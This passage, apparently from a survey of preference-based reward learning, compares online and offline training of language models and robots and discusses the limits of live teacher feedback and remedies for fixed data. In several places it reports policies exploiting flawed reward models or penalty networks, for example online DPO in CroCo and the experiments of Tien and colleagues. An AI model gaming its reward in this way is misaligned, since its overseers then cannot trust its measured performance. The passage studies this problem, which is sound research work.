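A live learner can use the same uncertainty in the opposite way. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons covered least, which in the docking example is the query about the curtain. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) applies this contrast to language models. Its offline version is pessimistic, while its online version adds an optimistic term that makes the model produce more unfamiliar responses, which are then labelled.

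### Online and offline training of language models

Offline preference training uses a fixed set of compared responses, while online training keeps adding comparisons of the current model's responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses with the latest weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method.

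| Training | Update of the writing model | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every training step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every training step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Updating the writing model every 100 steps worked just as well in mathematics, at 58.9%. If this carries over to human teachers, they could label new behaviour in occasional batches instead of always being present. But no person answered new questions in this study. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model scored the other responses. The results show that judging current behaviour helps when the judge remains reliable, but the study didn't measure the benefit of correcting the judge.

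Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain the gap through coverage. A large enough first batch of comparisons moves the model closer to the target. Its next responses are then more like the target's, so comparing them reveals more about the remaining errors. In their simplified setting, reaching an error of ε takes about C ln(1/ε) comparisons online, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target. Any learner limited to the starting model's responses needs about C/ε² in the worst case. At an error of 0.1, that is 2.3C comparisons versus 100C, ignoring constants. The proof assumes the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

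Coverage may not be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data alone could explain the difference. Models trained offline were better at classifying pairs but worse at writing responses than models trained online. This resembles the result of Tien and colleagues, whose reward models were accurate on pairs but produced poor behaviour.

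The source of the fixed data also matters. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that models gave their own responses a higher probability than responses from an outside dataset in 84–96% of comparisons. Outside data therefore often cover text the model would rarely write. But fixed data can also come from the learner itself. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent offline on about 21,000 pairs of its starting model's attempts, pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst.

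Offline data can be enough in at least three situations, including when someone designs the data for coverage. Kim and colleagues describe a way to choose responses before training so that learning needs only two rounds and no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target.

Another is when the model is too weak to produce useful new behaviour. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), online reinforcement learning with a 0.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on school mathematics than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter model found enough correct solutions to learn from and solved 58.0% of the problems, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

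Offline training can also be better when the reward model has faults that the model being trained could exploit. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved steadily and kept its gain, while online DPO stayed close to its starting level, although both used the same reward model. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset.

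### The limits of asking

Asking for new comparisons helps only if the teacher recognises the fault. Oh and colleagues, using a weak automatic judge, saw high win rates even when a model's general abilities had collapsed. People can also mislead a learner while watching it. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

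Even accurate comparisons of the learner's new behaviour may not be enough to correct the reward. In a test they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues added live comparisons to their fixed data. In each of 50 rounds, they ran the latest policy ten times, labelled the new trajectories against each other and against the old ones, and continued training the reward and the policy. The reward still predicted comparisons accurately, but the policy still performed poorly. This may have happened because they adjusted an already misleading reward instead of fitting a new one, but they didn't test this.

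The result conflicts with Ibarz and colleagues' finding that live labels prevented lasting exploitation. Together, the experiments suggest that live questions make correction possible but don't guarantee it.

Questions about the learner's own behaviour also correct rewards that are too high more readily than rewards that are too low. A robot that overvalues the curtain goes there and the teacher sees the mistake, but a robot that undervalues a useful shortcut avoids it, so the teacher never gets to compare the shortcut. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes a similar limit for language models, since online preference training depends on what the model produces. Demonstrations from a person can help the learner reach behaviour that it undervalues, as can random draws from a posterior, which dueling posterior sampling uses.

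Trying the behaviour may cause harm. A judge can read a bad chatbot response before anyone relies on it, but a teacher can judge a real robot's drive off a ledge only after it has happened. Training in a simulator avoids this harm if the simulator models the danger correctly. Ibarz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a person blocks unsafe actions during training. That person has to notice the danger in time, which is harder than comparing two finished clips.

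### Remedies for fixed data

The most direct remedy is to vary features independently when recording. The docking robot's owner could move the lamp away from the dock, or record one run to the curtain and rank it last. For the feeding robot, the recordings should include spoons that go past the mouth. This works only for problems that someone anticipates, so it helps to list the features that change along with quality in the existing recordings, then look for cases where one changes without the other.

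Changing the reward model's inputs can also help. A developer who knows that joint speed is irrelevant can remove it, just as Brown and colleagues masked the score for T-REX. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model had all the measurements it needed but couldn't combine them to detect a successful scratch. Adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved the policy. Designing such inputs requires some of the task knowledge that learning from comparisons was meant to replace.

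Pessimism is useful when nobody can collect more data. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues recommend approximations such as a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The form of the penalty matters, because performance got worse when Tien and colleagues penalised behaviour that looked unlike the training data. They measured how unlike it was with a separate network, trained in advance and then left unchanged, and the policy learned to exploit that network too.

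Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) instead measures the departure directly, using the probabilities that the current and original language models give to newly written responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) introduced the method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how it combines a penalty for this departure with an ordinary DPO loss on the fixed comparisons. HyPO requires generating new responses but not labeling them.

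If the teacher can return even briefly, the developer can train a policy, watch what it does and add its worst behaviour to the ranking. Bayesian REX needed only one extra ranking to correct its estimate of an idle policy in Seaquest. A policy is worth checking closely if its predicted return is far above that of every demonstration, although a real improvement can also score that high. In the docking example, the direct route and the curtain both score higher than the best demonstration, and only someone who watches the two runs can tell which is the improvement.
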